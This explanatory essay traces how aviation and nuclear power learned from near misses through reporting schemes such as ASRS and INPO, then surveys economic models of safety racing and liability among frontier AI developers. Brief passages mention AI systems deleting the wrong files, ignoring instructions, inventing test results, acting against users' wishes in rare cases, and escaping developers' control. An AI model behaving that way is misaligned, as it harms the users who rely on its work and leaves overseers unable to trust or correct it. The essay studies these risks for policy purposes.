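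TWA knew that pilots might misinterpret "cleared for the approach", and both it and the US Air Force had told the FAA so. The FAA itself had warned controllers of a similar misunderstanding in December 1970, in a notice that it cancelled the following June. But TWA's pilots had not heard that a crew had almost died at Dulles a few weeks before because of the phrase. Knowing this might have persuaded the captain to ask for the minimum altitude, as a pilot from another airline had done about half an hour before the crash. That pilot had received a similar clearance far from the airport, and he landed safely after asking.

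### The valve at Davis-Besse

The reactor at Three Mile Island normally kept its water under enough pressure to stop it from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser controlled the pressure, and operators used the water level in it to judge whether the reactor had enough water. A relief valve on top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too far, and was supposed to close afterwards. If the valve stuck open, water escaped and the pressure fell, so water around the hot fuel began to boil. The steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level there could rise while the reactor was losing water.

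On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from Babcock & Wilcox, the company that also supplied Three Mile Island. The emergency pumps started, but the operators saw the water level rising and interfered with them. About 20 minutes after the relief valve stuck, they closed a second valve and stopped the leak. The reactor was at only 9 per cent of full power and suffered no serious damage.

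At Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979, the reactor was running at nearly full power when its relief valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They had been trained to keep the pressuriser from filling completely, so they cut the flow from the emergency pumps from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Coolant escaped through the valve for more than two hours. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, later defended the operators in his article *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

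Very little radioactive iodine escaped from the plant. The Kemeny Commission estimated that the accident would cost $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the owner could repair the reactor, but the reactor never ran again.

### Where the warnings stopped

Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox had understood the danger. In November 1977, Joseph Kelly wrote a memo about operators turning off the pumps. In February 1978, his colleague Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling, sent a stronger one to the company's licensing manager. In *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, Dunn (1978) insisted that the pumps run at full flow until they could make up for the reactor's heat. He also warned that the Davis-Besse event would quite possibly have uncovered the core if the reactor had been at full power.

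The department that advised customers was unsure about Dunn's instruction, because running the pumps longer might overfill and damage the system. In August 1978 it asked another department to settle the question. No instruction had reached the plants by the following March. The Kemeny Commission found that relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and that the company had neither told its customers nor emphasised the problem in its own training. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, had independently worked out how a rising water level might mislead operators. Babcock & Wilcox received his report in April 1978, took nine months to reply, and did not pass his concern on to the plants.

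The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, also failed to warn operators. It had investigated Davis-Besse, and one of its officials pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this kind of mistake. American plants had by then operated for more than 400 reactor-years in total, and a 1974 government study implied that an accident like Three Mile Island should be expected by about that point.

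Babcock & Wilcox had more reason than United to keep quiet, since a warning would have drawn attention to faults in its own equipment and training. But the memos look more like an unresolved argument between engineers than a decision to hide something. The law already required the company to report serious defects, and its licensing manager acknowledged under questioning by the Kemeny Commission that it had reporting duties. The NRC's *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21* (1980) examined whether the company had broken the rule. The agency later proposed a $100,000 fine, about a ten-thousandth of the lowest estimate of what the accident cost.

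Even if Babcock & Wilcox had sent a warning, the staff at Three Mile Island might have been slow to use it. The people who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background and no instructions on what to look for. A report could take months to reach the training department, and several more months could pass before anyone there read it. The department held one two-hour class a year on events elsewhere. The plant lacked what Cohen and Levinthal call absorptive capacity. A relief valve had also stuck at Three Mile Island itself a year before the accident, and the plant's owner responded by installing the misleading light. Still, Dunn wrote his memo 13 months before the accident, which was probably long enough even for this system, and the Kemeny Commission concluded that his warning could have prevented the accident.

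### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The FAA set up a reporting scheme in April 1975, five months after the TWA crash. On an early form, the agency promised not to discipline people who reported an incident within five days. But the reports went to the FAA itself, which could take away a pilot's licence. The FAA recognised that its role as an enforcer would deter people from reporting, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. It therefore asked NASA to collect the reports instead, since NASA had aviation experts but no power over pilots or airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976 with FAA funding.

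Anyone can report a hazard or a mistake to NASA. Suppose a pilot accidentally descends below his assigned altitude. He describes what happened on a form that has a separate strip for his name and contact details. Two analysts read the report within three to five days, according to a NASA (2021) presentation. NASA explains elsewhere that its analysts are retired controllers and mechanics, and active or retired pilots. They can use the strip to contact him if they need to know more. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to him without keeping a copy. The analysts delete anything in the report that might identify him or anyone else involved.

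The returned strip gives the pilot some protection if the FAA finds out about the mistake in another way, such as from radar records. The rules are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The agency may still record that he broke a regulation, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he meets these conditions:

- He broke the rule by accident, and the event did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that he is unfit to fly.
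- The FAA has not found him in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- He can prove that he sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he should have known about it.

The FAA also cannot use the report itself as evidence against him. But NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. Air traffic controllers get their immunity through a separate programme.

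NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards to those who can correct them, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. Other lessons appear in a monthly newsletter and a public database that airlines, unions, flight schools and researchers can search. In its first three months, the reporting system received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts, and the FAA and others responded to 108 of them, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. By 1997 it was receiving about 32,000 reports a year (*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) gives the starting figure as about 3,000). NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says it now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month. The total is over 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts, or about one alert per 280 reports.

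If the system had existed in October 1974, the United crew could have reported to NASA, and an alert about the Dulles approach could have reached the FAA and TWA weeks before Flight 514 crashed. Someone would still have had to act on the alert. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the system does not verify reports, and Connell explains that NASA neither demands corrections nor checks whether anyone has made them. NASA avoids that role because people might stop trusting it.

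### How reactor operators came to inspect each other

The companies that ran American reactors created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. They are all members and fund it. INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each plant roughly every two years. Some are its own staff and others are on loan from other operators, so a shift manager from one company may spend two weeks watching another company's control room. The team interviews staff, observes maintenance and training, and compares what it sees with the best practice elsewhere. INPO then gives the plant a confidential report and a rating from 1 (the best) to 5.

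Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed annual meeting where chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst. An executive near the bottom has to face peers who know what the rating means, and will find it much harder to convince them that the inspectors are unreasonable than to convince journalists or politicians.

INPO also collects reports of faults and near misses from every plant. Its analysts choose the important ones, work out what went wrong, and send recommendations to all members. The next team to inspect a plant checks whether it has carried them out. Under this system, a warning like Dunn's would have gone to every member, and an inspector would later have asked the operators at Three Mile Island what they would do if the valve stuck.

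Insurance adds a financial incentive. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the power companies own jointly, covers damage to plants and the cost of buying electricity during a long shutdown. It requires its members to belong to INPO, and a plant's INPO rating affects its premium. Insurance ordinarily weakens the incentive to be careful if the insurer cannot see how risky a customer is, and this arrangement partly solves that problem.

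In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees gives the best-known explanation for why competitors accepted all this. He argues that after Three Mile Island each company's future depended on the worst operator in the industry, because another serious accident anywhere might lead the public to demand the closure of every reactor. The accident had already closed reactors it hadn't damaged. In the spring of 1979 the NRC had other Babcock & Wilcox plants shut down for changes, and it kept the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed until October 1985. Operators also shared a financial risk, because federal law makes all of them contribute if the damage from one accident exceeds that plant's insurance. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor.

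Peer pressure did not always work by itself. INPO spent years warning the Philadelphia Electric Company about poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a damning letter, and early in 1988 the chief executive and the president left. Rees saw the NRC's power to close plants as essential to INPO's influence, even though INPO avoided acting as an informant for the NRC. The two organisations still work together and co-wrote the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

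### Choosing between learning and punishment

ASRS and INPO both separate learning from punishment, but in different ways. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) studied reporting systems in nine American industries for lessons that could apply to AI. They concluded that one system rarely serves both learning and punishment well, because people will not volunteer their mistakes to anyone who may fine them. An industry that wants both may need two systems, as nuclear power has. The table compares three schemes on some of the features they examine.

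| | ASRS | INPO's shared event reports | Reports the NRC requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Learning | Learning | Oversight |
| Who reports | Individuals | Plant operators | Plant operators |
| Who receives reports | NASA, which does not regulate airlines | A body that the operators fund | The regulator |
| Is reporting compulsory? | No | Yes, for members | Yes, by law |
| Who sees the lessons | Anyone, without names | Members | Mostly public |
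| Who presses firms to act | The FAA, if it chooses | Inspectors, other chief executives and the insurer | The NRC |

Wei and Heim point out that a regulator running a reporting scheme may be reluctant to invite reports that would make it look bad. Many of the problems behind Flight 514, for example, lay in the FAA's own procedures. An agency like the NTSB, which investigates but does not regulate, has less reason to defend past decisions.

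The right number of reporting channels depends on who sees the harm. In aviation and nuclear power, a fairly small group of trained people sees most incidents. Pesticides may injure a farm worker in one state and a shopper in another, so information about pesticide injuries in the United States comes from poison centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and several government agencies. Publishing reports can also be risky. Although every airline benefits from hearing about a confusing chart, publicising a weakness in a computer system may help an attacker before the owner can correct it. Wei and Heim therefore suggest treating safety and security incidents separately.

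### Evidence that firms learn from other firms' accidents

Researchers have looked for this kind of learning in several industries, usually by testing whether a firm has fewer accidents after others have had more. The most direct evidence from aviation is *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), by Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley. They used American data from 1990 to 2007, comparing each airline with its own record at other times, and found that airlines had fewer accidents after their own accidents and after those of other airlines. Airlines also improved after near misses, but only when the danger was obvious. The danger in United's near miss probably counts as obvious, since its crew realised they had flown too low over hills.

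In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan used data on accidents and less serious incidents at American airlines from 1983 to 1997 to study which kinds of accidents airlines learn most from. An airline's accident rate later fell more if its earlier accidents and incidents had varied causes, and this effect was stronger for specialised airlines than for those with a broad range of operations. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that managers who see a run of similar accidents are tempted to blame one familiar cause, such as pilot error, whereas a mixture of accidents forces them to look for deeper causes. A shared database may therefore help, because a safe airline has too few accidents of its own to provide much variety.

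Rockets fail far more often than airliners, which makes learning easier to measure. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Vinit Desai analysed orbital launches around the world from 1957 to 2004. Launch organisations improved more after failures, whether their own or other organisations', than after successes, and what they learned from failures lasted longer. Success can also hide a warning, as it did in October 2002, when a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis's fuel tank during launch and hit one of its boosters. The mission went well, and NASA kept flying. Three months later, foam struck Columbia's wing at launch, and the damage caused the shuttle to break apart on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

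*Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (2007), by Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin, covers the accident costs of the largest American freight railways from 1975 to 2001. The study inferred each railway's target accident rate from its own past record and those of its peers. Railways close to their target learned mainly from their own experience, while those well above or below it learned less from their own experience and more from other railways. A firm near its target may therefore ignore a competitor's accident because its own results look normal.

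In all these studies, accidents accumulate while technology improves, so the effect of better technology can be mistaken for learning. Suppose ten airlines each have one accident in the first year, better radar then cuts their accident rates by 5 per cent a year, and none of them learns from the others. After ten years, each airline's rate will be 40 per cent lower, and its nine competitors will have had about 72 accidents. A simple comparison would make it look as if the airline had become safer by learning from those accidents. Researchers try to remove such trends statistically, but if every firm learns the same lesson at the same time, they may remove the learning too. Baum and Dahlin's result is less exposed to this problem, because a general improvement in technology would not by itself explain why railways learned from different sources depending on their recent performance.

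Together, the studies give fairly good evidence that firms can learn from accidents elsewhere, but they do not show that the firms would have done so without help. Public investigators published the causes of major accidents involving the American airlines and railways in these samples, and many of the launch organisations belonged to governments.

### Did the remedies make flying and reactors safer?

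American flying became much safer after 1974, but ASRS was only one of several changes. The Flight Safety Foundation notes in an anniversary article that the TWA crash also led to calls for ground-warning systems and clearer communication between pilots and controllers. Flight 514's altimeter gave its first warning seven seconds before impact. The FAA soon required large airliners to carry equipment that could warn crews earlier, and it added a low-altitude alarm to controllers' radar. AOPA credits the ground-warning equipment and better communication for much of the improvement. Either could have saved Flight 514 even if nobody had heard about United's near miss.

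The number of ASRS reports can't show whether the system has made flying safer. Reporting is voluntary, so an increase may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots trust the system more. NASA tried to measure how often incidents actually occur by surveying pilots, but it cut the project short in January 2007, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety*, a review by Congress's auditors. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented. There are convincing examples of individual hazards that ASRS brought to light, but no reliable estimate of its overall effect.

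In January 2025, an army helicopter hit an airliner approaching National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The FAA had far more information than in 1974, but it still missed the pattern of earlier incidents. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* found that safety data had shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport. After one in which the aircraft came within 200 feet of each other, a group of controllers recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither (Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*). The Washington Examiner reported that NTSB staff told the board that the FAA had mostly examined the incidents one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and that managers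 often discouraged reports that made their facility look bad.

Nuclear plants have better statistics. American reactors produced about 58 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1979, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000. A typical plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two in 1990, according to the industry's own figures. *Learning by Accident?* (1996), by Paul David, Roland Maude-Griffin and Geoffrey Rothwell, analysed the timing of unplanned outages and found that their risk fell after Three Mile Island. A plant that seldom stops unexpectedly is probably well run, but these figures measure the risk of a meltdown only indirectly.

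INPO was not responsible for all of this improvement. After 1979 the NRC demanded better control rooms, more training on simulators and an engineer on each shift to advise the operators. The plants also gained years of experience. Some of the NRC's changes took effect slowly. In the 1990s POGO, a group that monitors the American government, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that operators had still not made, spread over at least 62 plants. No comparable group of American reactors stayed outside INPO, so nobody can compare plants with and without it.

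Alfred Marcus reported in *Implementing Externally Induced Innovations* (1988) that nuclear plants with poor safety records tended to follow the NRC's new rules mechanically, and their records stayed poor. Plants with good records retained more freedom to adapt the rules and continued to do well. This comparison cannot prove that freedom made plants safer, since better managers may have earned more of it. But it suggests that regulations alone were not enough and that INPO's inspectors had a useful role to play.

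In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Operators had found cracks at a similar plant the year before, and the NRC had asked for inspections by the end of that year. Davis-Besse's owner persuaded the NRC to wait until February. This time the warning had reached the plant, which had a regulator, an inspection scheme and its own history to learn from. The owner later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution, after admitting that its employees had given the NRC false information.

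### What made sharing worthwhile

Airlines and reactor operators had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. Their equipment and procedures were similar enough that one company could easily apply another's lessons. United and TWA used the same airports and radio phrases, and Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island had reactors from the same maker. A company with a different reactor design might have learned less from the stuck valve, though it could still have learned not to trust a light that showed only that the valve had been signaled to close.

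Airlines and power companies also had little to gain from keeping safety knowledge to themselves. Airlines rarely compete on safety, and an American power company in the 1980s usually had a local monopoly. Regulators based its prices on its costs, so it could recover much of its safety spending from customers. Market competition did not necessarily end this arrangement. About half of American reactors later passed to companies that sold power at market prices, and Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that their safety records improved. The new owners lost sales when a reactor shut down unexpectedly, so some of the things that made a plant safer also made it more profitable. INPO and the NRC also continued to inspect these plants.

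Regulators backed both schemes. The FAA gave pilots a reason to use ASRS by agreeing not to punish them, and plant operators had reason to heed INPO's warnings because the NRC could close their plants. A voluntary body without a regulator's support can expel a member that ignores it, but may then lose its only influence over the firm that most needs to change.

Finally, an accident at one company could hurt the rest. Rees emphasises this condition, which depends on outsiders being unable or unwilling to tell good operators from bad ones. If they did, a safe company might gain customers from a competitor's accident and have less reason to help prevent it. Airbus was in that position after the 737 MAX crashes, because airlines knew whose aircraft had failed.

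## What economic models say about rivalry between AI developers

An AI company might be in Airbus's position, gaining customers when a competitor's product fails, or in that of a reactor operator, whose business another company's accident could end. The difference matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Economists have built several mathematical models of competition in AI. In some, competition makes AI more dangerous, and in others it makes companies spend more on safety. These models rest on assumptions rather than accident records, so they are most useful for identifying which assumptions lead to each result.

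### Why reliable AI sells

Customers want an AI system that does what they ask. A company that uses one to write software may lose money the same day if the system deletes the wrong files, ignores an instruction or invents a test result. The company knows whose product it was using and can often switch to another. The argument that markets correct harmful products is strongest for work that customers can check, because there AI is an experience good and any harm appears soon.

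In AI research, "alignment" means making a system do what its developers and users intend, and there is some evidence that people prefer better-aligned systems. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked hired contractors to compare answers from two language models, which are programs that produce text. The contractors preferred the model trained to follow instructions, although the other was more than 100 times larger. Paying customers would probably have chosen the same way.

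So developers can expect to profit from making systems that follow instructions, get checkable facts right, protect the customer's files and keep the customer's secrets. They have less to gain from a system that refuses to help its user harm somebody else, since the refusal disappoints the user and benefits a stranger. Customers also cannot easily tell whether a system that behaves well in ordinary use would act against their wishes in rare circumstances, so in that respect AI is a credence good. A customer who paid extra for a system less likely to cause a worldwide disaster would get almost none of the benefit, like the mother who switched to unleaded petrol.

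In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, makes a similar distinction between kinds of accident. Trout argues that market forces add to the effect of liability when a firm's product causes the accident or the risk is small, but provide too little discipline for other catastrophic accidents.

### Caution as a shared problem

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong and colleagues modelled how the value of being first can weaken developers' incentives to invest in safety. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield considered how companies might avoid this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They accepted that customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to be careful, but care takes time and money, and a company that falls behind may lose its market. According to *The AI Risk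 Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, the likely result is that every company invests less in safety than it would prefer, and they all keep roughly the same positions in the race.

Askell and her co-authors listed five conditions that make it easier for AI companies to cooperate. It helps if companies trust each other to be careful, if they gain a lot when everyone is careful, and if a company loses little by being the only careful one. It also helps if a careless company gains little while its rivals are careful, and if all of them suffer when nobody is.

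*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models when competing firms release AI systems. Two firms each have a new system that may be unsafe. Each can release it now, or test it and release it one period later if the test finds nothing wrong. A safe system earns a profit, while an unsafe one harms society and the firm pays for part of the harm. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half of the market afterwards, for example because its users' data improve the product or because switching is inconvenient.

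Suppose the whole market is worth 1 in each of two periods. There is a 10 per cent chance that the systems are unsafe, and a firm serving the whole market would owe 10 in damages if its system were unsafe. Releasing immediately then has an expected value of 0.9 − 1, or −0.1, in the first period. Suppose also that tests always find the danger, that the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, and that a firm releasing alone keeps 70 per cent of the market. In the model, each firm has these expected profits over the two periods.

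| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests first | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Firm releases now | 0.53 | 0.40 |

A firm earns more by releasing immediately, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore release immediately and earn 0.40 each, although each would have earned 0.45 if both had tested.

If the first firm to release keeps only 58 per cent of the market, a firm that releases early while its rival tests earns 0.42, and the rival earns 0.38. Each firm therefore does best by copying the other. Both will test if each trusts the other to do so. Otherwise, both may release early, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out".

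They also find that competition can make firms release too late. When tests are poor, releasing a system may be the only good way to learn whether it is safe, and a rival with a similar system learns the result without taking the risk. Each firm may then wait for the other, so fewer release early than would maximise their joint profit. The same free-rider problem discourages firms from paying for accident investigations.

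Choi and colleagues recommend making firms pay for only part of the harm they cause. In their single-firm model, the best level of liability is L = D/(1 + C), where D is the harm to society and C is what consumers gain for each dollar of the firm's profit. If consumers gain $3 for each dollar of profit and the harm would be $40 billion, the firm should owe $10 billion. If it had to pay for all the harm while receiving only a quarter of the benefit, it would release its system too late or never. This result assumes that the firm can end the damage by withdrawing an unsafe system, which may be impossible if the system has escaped its control.

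The paper draws on the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review by a panel nominated by 30 governments and several international bodies. Companies under intense competitive pressure may spend less time and money on managing risks. But having very few developers is also dangerous, because a fault in one widely used system could disrupt banks, hospitals and other services at once.

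### Whether more rivals mean more danger

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of developers affects when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives and how risky it is. AGI is a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, firms compete to build it first. Each divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

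When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part. For example, suppose that winning is worth 100 to a firm and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000. If the firm joins two rivals, the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, and it has a one-in-three chance of winning if no catastrophe happens. If it stays out, the risk is still 18 per cent. Joining is worth about −173 and staying out −180, so the firm joins, although all three would be better off if nobody raced.

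This gives developers a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone lets each of them slow down without falling behind its rivals. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on the number of firms. With few competitors, extra money can make AGI safer because firms spend enough of it on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore consider policies such as mergers and a cautious public developer, as well as limits on resources.

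*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) concludes that two competitors can be worse than ten. The paper starts from the worry of some Manhattan Project physicists that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In its model, each player chooses how powerful to make its technology by relaxing the restrictions on it. If any player passes a limit that nobody knows in advance, a catastrophe destroys everyone. Otherwise the players compete for a prize, and players with more powerful technology have a better chance of winning it.

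Only the most reckless player affects the risk. Being more careful than that player is pointless, since it lowers a player's chance of winning without making anybody safer. All players therefore end up at the same level of recklessness, and the player who values victory most determines what that level can be. It can be sustained only if

(N − 1)/N² × π/(1 + π/N) × α ≤ ε

Here N is the number of players, π is the most eager player's value of winning divided by its loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how decisive a technical lead is. The left side is the temptation to be slightly more reckless than the others. On the right, ε is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when recklessness rises by 1 per cent. With α = 1 and π = 0.5, the temptation is 0.10 with two players, 0.07 with five and 0.04 with ten, because a small technical advantage is less likely to decide who wins in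 a larger field. But two is the worst number only if π is less than 1, because adding a third competitor increases the temptation for a player who would gain more from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe.

How much danger extra competitors add depends largely on whether their risks are independent. If five developers each run an independent 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, there is a 41 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. If all five have gone equally far towards the same unknown limit, as in Polborn's model, the combined risk is still 10 per cent. A single limit is plausible if all AI systems become dangerous at the same level of ability, but less so if the main danger is a mistake by one developer, because each additional developer could also make one.

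Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that the effect of adding developers depends on how their number changes the risk. If the industry's total risk at a given pace stays the same however many developers there are, each developer causes a smaller share of it and speeds up as others join. If each new developer adds a fixed risk of its own, individual developers may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

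Gan also estimates how much competition might speed up AI development. In Gan's model, three developers choose how much of their computing power to spend on research that makes AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. The period studied begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing developers take 18 months to complete this period, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1 per cent chance of catastrophe.

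These numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, then sets the importance of commercial leadership at the level needed to explain that share, so it is unsurprising that the contest for leadership turns out to be the main cause of the race. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest explains less than half of the difference in risk between racing and a common limit, according to one method of dividing that difference among its causes.

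Gan's model also gives a reason to doubt that voluntary audits would slow the race. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan argues that this leaves each developer with as much to gain from going faster as before. In the model, even requiring every developer to use a quarter of its computing power for safety would lower the risk only from 75 to 53.6 per cent.

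If all developers immediately published what they learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the pace of the common limit. In practice, they would publish late and keep some findings private, and what they did publish would help foreign competitors.

Developers may also cooperate without a rule if they expect to keep earning profits. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can race while their technology is still safe, then advance only as fast as safety research allows. If they have advanced slightly too far, they may do better by waiting for safety research to catch up, but if they have advanced much too far, racing is more profitable. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the winner takes almost everything. A greater risk of catastrophe then does not discourage the race,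 and it widens the range of conditions in which firms release early even though they expect to lose by doing so.

### Firms that build on another company's AI

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a different part of the industry and reaches a more favourable conclusion about competition. One supplier provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The supplier decides how much safety training to give the model, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own training before deciding how much to sell. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may damage its reputation or pay a fine, while the supplier suffers no direct loss.

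An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take business from the others. Someone who owned all the agencies would see no profit in moving customers from one to another, so competing agencies aim for a higher level of safety than would maximise the industry's profit. When the agencies pay for some of the training themselves, Tsoy's equations imply that their level of safety exceeds the most profitable one by a factor of

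[(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)]^(1/(1+β))

where m is the number of agencies, γ (between 0 and 1) is how similar their services are, and β is how quickly accidents become rarer with more training. With five agencies, γ = 0.8 and β = 1, competition almost doubles the amount of safety training behind each chatbot.

But the amount that maximises industry profit may be too low for everyone else. Tsoy also calculates the amount that would maximise the sum of profits and consumers' gains, not counting the direct harm accidents do to consumers. Five very similar agencies would exceed this amount, but two would always fall short of it. Adding agencies also cuts each one's profits, so each is willing to pay for less safety on its own.

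The supplier makes every agency safer through its training but recovers only part of that benefit in fees. It may therefore spend too little on training even to maximize the industry's total profit. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for more training, but each negotiates alone. Moving some of their existing liability to the supplier would not help, because the supplier would raise its fees to cover the cost. Tsoy expects these results to hold with several suppliers, since in the model competition between them lowers fees without changing how much they invest in safety.

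### The assumption that divides the models

The models differ most in what happens to a firm that becomes more careful. In Tsoy's model, the firm has fewer accidents to pay for and wins customers, and safety training does not delay its product or make it less useful. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the firm has less to spend on speed and is more likely to lose the race, while its rivals share the benefit of the lower risk.

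| Model | Players and choice | What they can win | Who bears the harm | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Developers divide resources between speed and safety | Being first to AGI | Everyone, including rivals | More firms mean more speed and more risk |
| Polborn | Developers choose how few restrictions to accept | A contest that favours the strongest technology | Every player | Two rivals are worst if the prize is worth less than the harm |
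| Gan | Developers choose how much computing power goes to research | Commercial leadership | Every developer | Competition greatly shortens development |
| Choi and colleagues | Two developers release now or test first | A larger share of the market | Society, with the firm paying part | Firms may release too early or wait too long |
| Tsoy | A supplier and the firms using its AI choose safety training | Sales for the firms, fees for the supplier | The firm that has the accident | Competing firms exceed the most profitable level of safety, but the supplier may not reach it |

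Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do not study everyday mistakes, so both could be right about the same developer. Competition might lead the developer to spend more on preventing wrong answers, which customers notice, and less time looking for dangers to the rest of the world. Fewer customer complaints would then be poor evidence that AI was becoming safer in other ways.

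### Harm larger than the developer

A large enough accident could make even the richest developer judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for all the harm it caused. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of an accident that would do $10 trillion of harm, and a $30 billion safety measure would halve that risk. The measure would cut society's expected harm from $100 billion to $50 billion, so it is well worth buying. But the developer can lose no more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so the measure would cut its own expected loss only from $10 billion to $5 billion. It doesn't buy the measure, because it would be spending $30 billion to save $5 billion.

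The problem would disappear if the accident did only $100 billion of harm, since the developer could pay in full. Trout's introduction does not include judgment-proofness in its list of the problems he detects among frontier developers, which are these:

- a race for market share
- too little safety research, because rivals share its benefits
- damage to the whole industry's reputation from one company's accident
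- overconfident founders

The largest developers can probably pay enough in damages for liability to give them the right incentive to prevent accidents costing tens of billions of dollars. Liability no longer does this when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. A developer might be unable to compensate victims fully even for smaller harms, because much of its value consists of expected profits that could vanish after a serious accident.

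Compulsory insurance could make a developer pay for some of the risk in advance. If an insurer covered $6 trillion of harm, halving the 1 per cent risk would lower a fair premium by $30 billion a year, just enough to pay for the safety measure within a year. But $6 trillion is far more than insurers could pay. Insurance can still help with smaller disasters if the insurer inspects its customers and charges careless ones more, as the insurer jointly owned by nuclear operators does.

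Trout wants the law to require such cover for catastrophic risks, ideally from a single specialised insurer that the developers own together. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns. He doubts that a suitable insurer would appear without government action. Critics of this approach point out that insurers have sometimes set their prices too low to win market share, and have encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information instead of becoming safer. A single insurer would have less reason to underprice, because it would have no competitors to undercut.

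## Chatbots that please their users and harm some of them

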